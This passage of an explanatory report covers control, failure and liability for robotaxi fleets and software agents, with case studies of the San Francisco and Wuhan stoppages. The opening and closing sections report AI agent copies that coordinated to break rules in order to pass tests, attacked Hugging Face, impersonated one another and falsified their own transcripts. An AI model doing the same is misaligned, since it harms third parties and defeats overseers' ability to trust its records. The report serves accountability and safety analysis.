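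Anderson's prediction that rogue groups will tend to develop more ambitious goals than their members is more speculative. Anderson reasons that an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others. The July agents did recruit others after getting stuck, and their methods became more extreme, but their goal was still to pass a test.

Wijk and colleagues traced how one request for help led to the attack, but only an experiment can show how much the group itself contributed. A developer could give copies the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment, let only half of them communicate, and compare how many in each half break the rules.

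## Central command, local decisions and mixed designs

The agents on OpenAI's improvised message boards had no controller, so a few of them began assigning work to the rest, though they had no power to enforce it. A fleet's owner can set in advance who makes which decisions. Under centralised control, one controller, human or machine, chooses or approves the actions of many copies. Under distributed control, each copy chooses its own actions based on its inputs and any messages it receives. Most robotaxi fleets combine the two, and several mass stoppages in 2025 and 2026 depended on what the cars did when central control was slow to respond or unreachable.

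### From a single optimiser to local rules

These four designs run from the most central to the most local:

| Design | Information it needs | Time per decision | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single optimiser | Every car's position and destination | Seconds to minutes | Failure of the centre or its links |
| Intersection manager | Paths of the cars approaching one crossing | Under a second, ahead of time | Failure at that crossing, or drivers without radios |
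| Remote help on request | What one car's sensors show | Seconds | A lost link, or more requests than staff can answer |
| Local choice with agreed rules | What the car itself can sense | Under a second | Cars that read the situation differently |

Under central command, a single optimiser looks for the best combination of actions and sends each car its part. If each of 1,000 cars has two possible routes, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so the optimiser can't check them all and has to approximate. Traffic also changes while it calculates. The central server in the Interstate 24 test used traffic data about three minutes old, which was recent enough for suggesting speeds but would be useless for braking.

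The computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed an intersection manager in 2004. An approaching car radios its expected arrival time, speed, lane and size. The manager divides the crossing into small squares and simulates the car's path through them. If no other car has reserved any of those squares for the same moment, the manager grants a reservation. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another. A car without a reservation must stop before the crossing, so new arrivals wait there if the manager fails.

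Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote agents answer specific questions from a car, which does its own driving and can reject their advice. The agents don't watch cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The typical delay in each direction was 0.15 seconds for agents in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 6 to 10 metres. The agent also needs time to think, so remote advice can help a car that has stopped at a confusing crossing but would come too late to prevent an imminent collision.

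Outsiders can't easily judge how many remote helpers a fleet of autonomous vehicles needs. Senator Markey said that none of the seven companies that answered his questions disclosed how often its helpers step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A four-way stop combines local choice with an agreed rule. The first car to arrive goes first, and a driver only has to see who else has stopped. The rule still works when a network fails, but it can't direct a car around a jam three streets away.

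### What central routing can gain

In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou described how individual choices can waste everyone's time on the roads. Suppose 1,000 cars drive into a city each morning. A wide road always takes 60 minutes. A short road takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of cars that use it. The short road is never slower than the wide one, so every driver who wants to arrive as early as possible takes it, and all 1,000 cars need 60 minutes.

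A central router would instead minimise the average time:

T(x) = x · 60x + (1 − x) · 60.

The derivative, 120x − 60, is zero at x = 1/2. With 500 cars on each road, drivers on the short road take 30 minutes and the others take 60, for an average of 45. When drivers choose selfishly, the average trip takes 60/45, or 4/3, as long as the optimum. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 on any road network where the delay on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. If the delay on the short road rose with the fourth power of traffic, the ratio would be about 2.15.

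Nobody's journey is longer than before, but any car on the wide road could save about half an hour by switching to the short one. A controller can order cars not to switch. A toll on the short road worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would also work, because it would make the two roads equally attractive.

Copies of one policy may be able to coordinate without a central controller. If each car independently takes the short road with probability 1/2, the expected average travel time is within a second of the optimum. This works only if the designers know the roads in advance. A controller is more useful when conditions change, such as when a crash closes a road.

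The gain is also smaller if the fleet makes up only part of the traffic. Suppose it has 200 of the 1,000 cars, and the other 800 always take the short road. To minimise its own passengers' average time, the fleet sends 100 cars each way. Its passengers then average 57 minutes, while everyone else takes 54, so outsiders save twice as much time as the fleet's own passengers. If the fleet minimised everyone's average time instead, it would send all 200 cars along the wide road. Its passengers would save no time, and everyone else would take 48 minutes.

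### Too many questions at once in San Francisco

A traffic light is a small central controller. On 20 December 2025, many of San Francisco's traffic lights went dark after a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo's cars had a local rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

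Waymo's cars sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that requests rose far above normal from about 5 p.m. Answers took longer, and some cars stood still at dark crossings. The company suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. A car that may reject advice is formally in charge of its own driving, but it still depends on the centre if it waits for that advice before moving.

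A simple queue shows why such a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose 800 cars are in the area and 30 agents each need half a minute per answer, so together they can answer 60 requests a minute. If each car asks every ten minutes, 80 requests arrive in the first minute and 20 remain unanswered. The backlog keeps growing until 200 cars are standing still. The other 600 then send only 60 requests a minute, which is exactly what the agents can handle. With these invented figures, the long-run results are:

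| A moving car asks every | Requests per minute if all cars move | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 13 | 7 | 30 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 53 | about 28 | about 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 200 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 160 | 500 | 8 minutes 20 seconds |

Quadrupling the number of requests from the first row to the second hardly lengthens each stop, but a further 50% increase makes stops more than six times as long. On ordinary days, cars need help at unrelated times, so their requests average out and a small staff is enough. A blackout makes all the cars in the area request help more often at the same time. The model also underestimates the delays, because a stopped car can block others that then need help themselves.

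Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city's records probably understate the total, because staff were busy with the emergency. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, which prevents new trips but doesn't remove cars already on the street.

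A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Dispatchers made 31 calls totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo car blocked its way. At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters had to move a Waymo car near the burning substation, so the surge in requests did not cause every problem.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as without power, so that cars there send requests less often. In the queue model, sending requests every 15 minutes instead of every 10 reduces the number of stopped cars from 200 to about 28. Hiring more agents could do the same, but they would have little to do on most days. If someone marks the wrong region, however, every car there receives the same false context.

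### Robotaxis that block other robotaxis

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the cars in pictures of the blackout were blocking others from the same fleet. Clearing such a jam may require freeing the cars in a particular order, which Smith argues may be difficult if the cars and the remote agents treat each vehicle as independent.

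Suppose five cars stand in a line and all ask for help. Only the front car can move, and advice expires if a car can't use it at once. An agent who works from front to back clears the line with five answers. If the requests are in the opposite order, the first four answers are useless and only the fifth frees a car. The remaining four cars ask again in the same order, so clearing the whole line takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 answers, which triples the work when the agents are already overloaded.

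If four cars around a block are each waiting for the next one to move, none can go forward until one of them reverses or turns into a side street. A car that considers only its own route has no reason to do this, but a controller that sees all four can choose which one gives way. A local rule can also prevent some of these jams. If no car enters a crossing until there is room on the far side, the crossing stays open for cross traffic.

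Smith also suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests, which could make delays longer than a staff shortage would. Smith was speculating, and also considered that the cars might have lost their wireless links or rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's account is evidence of a backlog, but it doesn't show how well the company sorted the requests.

### A lost link in Wuhan and empty batteries on the Fourth of July

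On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers spent nearly two hours in their cars, afraid to step out into fast traffic. Other vehicles ran into a few of the stopped cars, but nobody reported injuries.

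The police gave only a "system failure" as the cause. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence of a more specific cause. One passenger heard a recorded message in the car that mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication with Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. The passenger's car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded, which suggests that the car could still drive.

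In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud and had therefore made a "minimal risk" stop where they were. But Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A lost connection is the most likely explanation, though a fault that reached all the cars through their shared software would look much the same to onlookers.

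Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) treats the Wuhan and San Francisco stoppages as evidence that central cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable. That explanation fits Wuhan well if the cars lost their connection to the central system. In San Francisco the connection seems to have worked, but there were too few people at the other end. A second network connection might have kept the Wuhan cars moving, but it would not have reduced the backlog in San Francisco.

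Neither explanation fits what happened in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. After a fireworks display, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). People saw cars stand still for up to 20 minutes, and clearing them took several hours, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026).

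The crowd would have caused a jam without any robotaxis, so the fleet's share of the delay is unclear. Still, a central dispatcher is well placed to prevent this kind of failure. A car can check its own battery but not how many other copies are heading for the same park. A dispatcher can check both and keep cars with low batteries away.

### Agreement among several controllers

If one controller can fail, a fleet's owner could run several and have them agree on each order. They need a protocol for this, because a broken or hacked controller might send different messages to different members. In 1980 the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that reaching agreement despite f such members requires at least 3f + 1 in total. (Fewer are enough if all messages carry unforgeable signatures and arrive on time.)

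A group of three can't tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose A sends an order to B and C. B receives "go" from A, but C reports receiving "wait". B can't tell whether A sent two different orders or C is misreporting.

Adding a fourth member, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A sent and follow the majority. If A is faulty and sends "go", "go" and "wait", all three end up with the same list and choose "go". If A is sound and sends "go" but D is faulty, B and C each get "go" from A and from each other, so D can't outvote them.

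Larger groups often use a vote in which an order needs 2f + 1 supporters. They can't demand more, because f members may never answer. Any two sets of 2f + 1 supporters share at least

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

members. At least one of these is sound, and a sound member never supports two conflicting orders. So two conflicting orders can't both pass.

The guarantee depends on there being no more than f faulty members, which is a reasonable assumption if they fail separately. Identical copies can all become faulty at once. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of being faulty. The table shows the chance that more than f are faulty, first for independent faults and then for a correlation of 0.9, using the same simple model as for correlated votes:

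| Members | Faults tolerated | Independent faults | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.059% | 0.91% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.0034% | 0.90% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.0002% | 0.90% |

Ten controllers are hardly safer than one if their faults are correlated. Copies that share a mistake will agree on it, so they may follow the protocol perfectly and still be wrong. If all four members mistake a dark signal for a green one, they will unanimously order the car to go.

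The protocols still help against faults that copies don't share, such as a failed disk or a break-in on one machine. Controllers written by different teams would share fewer errors, though Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would by chance. If every controller reaches the cars through one network, agreement among the controllers doesn't help when that network fails.

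### Safe fallback without a link

A car that loses contact with the centre needs a fallback it can carry out alone. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't should arguably count as level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which doesn't.

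The final draft of China's new safety standard for autonomous driving required cars to handle a situation with their own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to 凤凰网's July article. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

A good fallback for a car that loses its link has several steps. In clear conditions, the car could finish its trip, or at least drive to a place where it can park. If its sensors are also failing, it could pull over at the next gap. It would stop in the lane only if moving were more dangerous. These steps would also spread the cars out, because their surroundings differ, whereas a rule to stop at once would leave each car where it was.

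Even pulling over is harder for a fleet than for one car. At 7 metres each, 829 cars need 5.8 kilometres of free kerb, so designers have to test a fallback with as many cars as might use it at once.

### Limits on acting at the same time

During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots "in waves", so that they wouldn't add to the congestion. A controller can similarly cap how many copies may do something at once, such as drive into one neighbourhood.

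In the queue model, if each car sends a request every ten minutes, capping the area at 500 cars would reduce the number standing still from 200 to about 25. It would also reduce the number moving from 600 to about 475, so the company would complete fewer trips. That seems worthwhile in an emergency, when each stopped car can block a bus or an ambulance.

A fleet also needs to limit requests for help when a lost link returns. If 800 cars reconnected at the same moment and all asked for help, agents who together answer 60 requests a minute would need over 13 minutes to reach the last one. Cars that can continue safely shouldn't ask, and the rest could wait a random time or send the most urgent requests first.

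A cap that depends on messages from the central controller fails when the link fails. Each car could instead carry a permit that expires after, say, ten minutes unless the controller renews it. If the permit expired, the car would leave the area or park rather than stop where it was.

Some orders are best given to the whole fleet at once. In November 2026 a California regulator ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, and the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)).

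### Staged software releases

In a staged release, a company installs new software in a few cars, watches them, and then installs it in the rest. Suppose a fleet has 4,000 cars and an update contains a fault that stops a car about once in 1,000 days of driving. If 40 cars run the update for five days, that gives 200 days of driving and an 18% chance of seeing the fault. With 400 cars, the chance rises to 86%. Installing the update in every car at once would cause about four stops a day.

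This works for faults that appear in ordinary driving. If a fault appears only in a citywide blackout, and such blackouts occur once a year, a ten-day trial has less than a 3% chance of including one. The trial may end without a problem, and all 4,000 cars will then have the fault when a blackout happens. San Francisco's confirmation checks had a similar weakness. Waymo says they were effective during smaller outages, but those outages didn't test what would happen when hundreds of cars needed answers at once.

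Developers have to simulate such events, with a whole fleet facing dark signals, a broken link and too few agents. Two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in emergency simulations, Smart Cities Dive reported. China's standard will require simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before deployment, according to *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Zhang, 2026). These tests will reveal fleet-level faults only if they involve many cars at once.

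A staged release leaves the fleet running two versions for a while, so the company should first test them together for clashing conventions. It also needs to confirm that the old version is safe to return to, which Knight Capital's staff had not done.

Baidu resumed service in Wuhan in stages, by area. Apollo Go began accepting rides again in three districts in early August 2026, about four months after the stoppage, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes them as outlying areas with simpler traffic. Starting there limits the harm if the cars stop again, but months of driving without incident on a working network would provide little evidence of how the cars behave when the network fails.

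## Who answers for what a fleet does

A robotaxi can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so when a hundred of them stop in the road, a person or company has to answer for it. Deciding who is hard when many people played a part. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. Each contributor may have known too little, or made too small a difference, to deserve much blame, even if the harm was clearly avoidable.

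A shared policy reduces the number of separate decision-makers who might be responsible. If a hundred cars driven by copies of one AI enter a closed lane, the copies have all applied one rule, whereas a hundred human drivers would each have decided for their own reasons. The company that trained the policy could have looked for the fault in a simulator.

Many people in the company contributed to what the cars did. One engineer chose the training data, another set the passing distance, and a manager decided how many remote agents to hire. But the company can answer for all of them, as employers generally do for their staff, even if no one has worked out who made the mistake. Responsibility is harder to assign with agents built on language models, because the model's developer, the business that wrote the instructions and the customer who set the task may be unrelated. It is also harder to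 assign when two companies' cars make a decision together.

### Two makers and one cyclist

Suppose a load falls off a lorry in front of car A. Car B is beside A in the next lane, and a cyclist is riding near the kerb on B's other side. The cars belong to different companies, each of which makes and runs its own cars. If A only brakes, its passenger has a 20% chance of serious injury. Instead, A sends B a radio request to move over, B accepts, and A steers into the space. This protects A's passenger but gives the cyclist a 2% chance of serious injury. In this case, B hits the cyclist.

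To decide who caused an injury, lawyers often ask whether it would have happened but for a particular act. B would have stayed in its lane if A hadn't sent the request or if B had refused it, so both companies' cars caused the injury. Whoever loaded the lorry badly also caused it. The test doesn't divide responsibility among them.

It can also clear a company that looks responsible. If B's own camera had detected the load and B would have moved over anyway, A's request made no difference. Investigators could not be sure of this with human drivers, but they can rerun B's policy on the recorded inputs without A's message. They need the same software version and, if the policy chooses at random, the same random numbers.

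Nobody at either company chose to injure this cyclist. Engineers at each company chose rules for sending and accepting requests, and each set of rules may look sensible on its own. But if A's engineers assumed that the car receiving a request would check for cyclists, and B's engineers assumed that the car sending it had already checked, then neither car checks when A's car sends a request to B's. A single company could have found this gap by simulating two of its own cars, but two companies can easily miss it if each tests only its own half of the exchange.

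An investigator would need records from both companies to find such a gap, including the messages, the software versions, what each car detected, which options it considered and its risk estimate for each. The cars' clocks also have to agree. If B accepts a tenth of a second after A's request but B's clock is 0.3 seconds slow, the combined logs will put the acceptance before the request.

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles can ask for video and the car's speed, braking and steering data after a police officer reports a traffic violation. Those data would show B steering towards the kerb, but not that another company's car had sent it a request to do so.

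### British and European law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance who answers for a self-driving vehicle. Each vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle can travel without anyone on board able to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee it and handle its maintenance and insurance. In a case like the San Francisco blackout, the entity would answer for the rule that made cars wait for confirmation, and the operator would answer for having too few people to give that confirmation. One company could hold both roles. Cars A and B would have different entities, each responsible for its own car.

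Much of the Act was not yet in operation by late July 2026. Rules on permits for passenger services took effect on 15 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), but the government was still consulting on the safety principles. It can't authorise any vehicle until those principles take effect. Under the draft principles, a vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. That standard compares one vehicle with one driver, so it doesn't obviously cover a hundred vehicles stopping at once. The government plans to implement the full Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

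An older British law, from 2018, covers compensation. If a car that is driving itself causes an accident, even partly, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover money from others responsible. The cyclist could therefore claim from B's insurer without showing what A and B had agreed.

The EU's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that their updates introduce. Under its preamble, a substantial update counts as putting a new product on the market, so one update could bring a fleet of older cars under the new rules.

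Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it doesn't. They must consider the foreseeable effects of other connected products, which would include another maker's car. If both A and B were defective, the cyclist could claim the full amount from either maker, and the makers would divide the cost afterwards.

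However, a court might find that neither car was defective, because the agreed plan replaced a 20% risk with a 2% risk. The cyclist would then have to rely on national traffic law. In Germany, the keeper of a car generally has to compensate people the car injures, even if nobody was at fault.

### Notices for single cars and recalls for the whole fleet

Since 1 July 2026, California police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer leaves the notice in the car. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer reports a danger of injury.

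The California State Assembly points out that these notices carry no set penalty and that officers don't have to send the DMV a copy. The DMV therefore depends on companies to pass on complaints about themselves. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) explains that the DMV can also demand information from a company directly.

Each notice records a violation against a single car. If 4,000 copies each broke the same rule once a year, officers could record about 11 violations a day, each by a different car with an otherwise clean record. The pattern would be obvious only to someone who grouped the notices by software version.

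A recall treats the fleet as one product. In June 2026, Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Sometimes the software didn't recognise the zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the recalled product as Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, rather than a model of car, and estimates that all 3,871 units have the defect.

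It describes only 13 cases, six in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, though it mentions others. Even if each of the 13 involved a different car, that is about one car in 300. Waymo recalled the rest because they ran software with the same fault and could have made the same mistake in the same place.

Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, and its safety board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The company began updating the cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June. It owned all of them, so it had no other owners to notify. When Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars had driven past stopped school buses, it had updated every affected car before filing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Recalls of ordinary cars can take years because some owners never bring their cars in.

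But updating every car doesn't prove the defect is gone. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were controlling traffic. In its freeway ban, which took effect on 11 November, the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including cities far from the incidents.

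Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautioned that the software keeps changing, so that record may not apply to the current fleet. A policy can also be safer than human drivers on average and still have a dangerous fault that every copy shares.

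### What regulators did after the stoppages

In April 2026, four months after the San Francisco blackout, California adopted new rules for driverless cars. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one caller waited 53 minutes. If emergency officials close an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

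The DMV can now also limit a fleet's size, area or hours of operation. Before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so after Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a series of incidents in August 2023, the DMV had to get the company to agree to halve its fleet.

The blackout can't have prompted most of these rules, because the DMV published its first draft in August 2024. Two safety experts, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, wanted regulators to go further and require extra permits once a fleet passes a certain size, according to LexisNexis' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. This would make sense if the risk grows with fleet size, since a company with 50 cars could probably clear a stoppage by hand.

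California also requires companies to report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and whether several of their cars were stuck at once, but a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away. Waymo would have had to report fewer than 64 of its 1,593 long stops during the blackout, because in the other cases the cars eventually drove on by themselves. A better rule for fleets would also count the total time cars blocked traffic.

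China's response to the Wuhan stoppage affected the whole autonomous vehicle industry. The government stopped issuing new licences and told local authorities to carry out reviews, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). It also barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, as Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports. Baidu's competitors therefore faced restrictions because of a failure that wasn't theirs. This makes sense if their cars are likely to share the weakness, which nobody could rule out while the cause was unknown.

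### Strict liability or fault

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its cars cause even if it took reasonable care, while under a fault rule it pays only if it failed to take such care. In the earlier passing-distance example, even the safest setting, 1.25 metres from the cyclist, led to 84 injuries a year. The company would have to pay for all of them under strict liability, but it might pay for none under a fault rule, since it could argue that it had chosen the safest setting.

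Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove what was wrong with a policy they can't examine. Strict liability also spreads the cost. If each injury costs $200,000, the total is $16.8 million a year, or about 17 cents for each of the 100 million times a car passes a cyclist. The company would also have a reason to buy sensors that prevented 5% of the injuries if they cost less than $840,000 a year. Under a fault rule, it would have that reason only if a court was likely to find it negligent for keeping the old ones.

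The liability rule also affects whom the cars protect. If the company pays equally for everyone, 1.25 metres is the cheapest distance. If its contract halved what passengers could claim, the cheapest distance would be 1.5 metres, and if they could claim nothing, 2.0 metres. A company that owed compensation only to passengers would choose 1.0 metre. Lawmakers who limit compensation may therefore be choosing a lane position without realising it.

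The main argument for a fault rule is that strict liability could penalise the safer option. Suppose a company's robotaxis injure 84 people on trips where human drivers would have injured 120 and been at fault for half of those injuries. The company would pay for all 84 injuries under strict liability, while human drivers and their insurers would have paid for only 60. The higher costs could delay the switch to safer cars.

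Applying strict liability to human-driven cars too, as Germany does, would remove that disadvantage. With this change, strict liability seems the better rule for fleets, because a company can predict and insure against the cost of the injuries its fleet causes far more easily than a victim can investigate the company's software. Courts would still need to judge fault to punish a company that hid a defect, or to divide damages between two companies.

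### Liability and cooperation between makers

A maker could avoid liability for joint manoeuvres by programming its cars to refuse requests. Suppose a serious injury to the passenger or the cyclist costs $1 million, and each company compensates its own passengers. The table shows the expected costs when A asks B to move over:

| | A's company | B's company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B refuses | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
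| B accepts, and its company pays for the cyclist | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| B accepts, and the companies share the cost | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| B accepts, and A's company pays for the cyclist | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

Accepting reduces the total by 90%, but B's company saves money by refusing if it has to pay all or half of the cyclist's compensation.

This is a serious objection for a single encounter, but large fleets meet repeatedly. If each company's cars are the ones in trouble half the time, refusing every request costs each company an average of $100,000 per encounter, compared with $10,000 for accepting every request. The companies therefore have a strong incentive to sign a standing agreement, however they divide the compensation.

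Such an agreement is less attractive to a company whose cars rarely need help. The rule in the last row solves this, because B's company loses nothing by helping. But if B's company never had to pay, it would have little reason to make its cars check for cyclists, so it should remain liable to A's company for its own carelessness. The cyclist would get compensation without proving fault, and the companies would argue about fault between themselves.

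A fault rule would also make B's company willing to help, since neither company would pay if the plan was reasonable. But the cyclist would then bear the cost.

Under joint liability, a large maker could also have to pay all the damages if a small partner goes bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would reduce that risk.

### Responsibility for software agents

The EU directive covers software agents too, but only people, not companies, can claim under it, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. So it wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face after a break-in by another company's agents, or a customer whose agent bought the wrong ticket.

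Much depends on who governs the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no shared authority. They argue that every agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions.

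In one example, a contractor asks a company's assistant agent for a flight to Sydney. The assistant passes on an accurate but incomplete request. A booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

If one company runs both agents, it pays for the mistake whichever agent made it. If the booking agent belongs to a travel agency, the two companies have to settle who pays. They could agree in advance on a standard request form and a rule that the booking agent must ask about any empty field. They could then tell whether the assistant sent a wrong answer or the booking agent guessed. On the open internet, the assistant's company might not know who ran the other agent.

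Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely linked agents on purpose, apart from coding agents that hand out subtasks. But they warn that a company can lose full control without noticing, for example when a customer sends an agent to talk to the company's chatbot.

#### Identity and logs

Investigators can't tell who was responsible unless they know which copy did what. The model's name isn't enough, because thousands of customers may be running it. A useful record would identify the copy, the software version, the person or company it worked for, its permissions and any agent that started it. Reid and colleagues say that an agent that creates others should generally pass on only some of its own permissions. Many copies exist only briefly, so penalties have to fall on the people and companies behind them.

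Along with each message, the logs should record what the receiving agent inferred from it. In the flight example, this would reveal the booking agent's assumption about the executive. The original error may occur several steps before the visible one. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak that found that a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure and that later agents corrected few of the errors they received.

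Agents shouldn't be able to edit these records. On OpenAI's message boards in July 2026, agents could post under one another's names, and some falsified entries in their own transcripts. Detailed logs also contain customers' private information, so a company has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

### Incident reports and outside investigations

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a separate report on each would have hidden that they acted together. A good incident report would state how many copies were involved, which versions they ran and whether they communicated. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but prompt reports will be incomplete. After the San Francisco blackout, Smith argued that Waymo should say what it doesn't yet know, explain how it will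 reduce the risk of similar incidents, and later confirm when it has made the changes.

Companies may also leave out embarrassing facts, which is a reason to let outsiders investigate. The inquiry at OpenAI by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt shows that outside investigations can work quickly. OpenAI first planned two days of access, then twice invited the researchers back and gave them more data. The researchers accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models.

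However, OpenAI decided what the researchers could investigate. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to its own systems by agents, and its own investigation and planned remedies. The researchers could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had missed warnings or responded well, which someone would need to know to hold the company responsible. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the researchers' private report had over 100.

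An investigator who depends on invitations also has a reason to be tactful. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from allowing such inquiries and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who will have legal powers to obtain evidence about accidents, and it will be an offence not to comply with their directions. They will make safety recommendations without assigning blame, which should make engineers more willing to talk. Victims will still need another way to get evidence for a claim, such as the court-ordered disclosure in the EU directive.

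An inspectorate for software agents could work the same way, and could have demanded the records that OpenAI kept out of scope. It would need its own computing power and a model unrelated to the one under investigation, because no team of people could read a thousand transcripts of that length.
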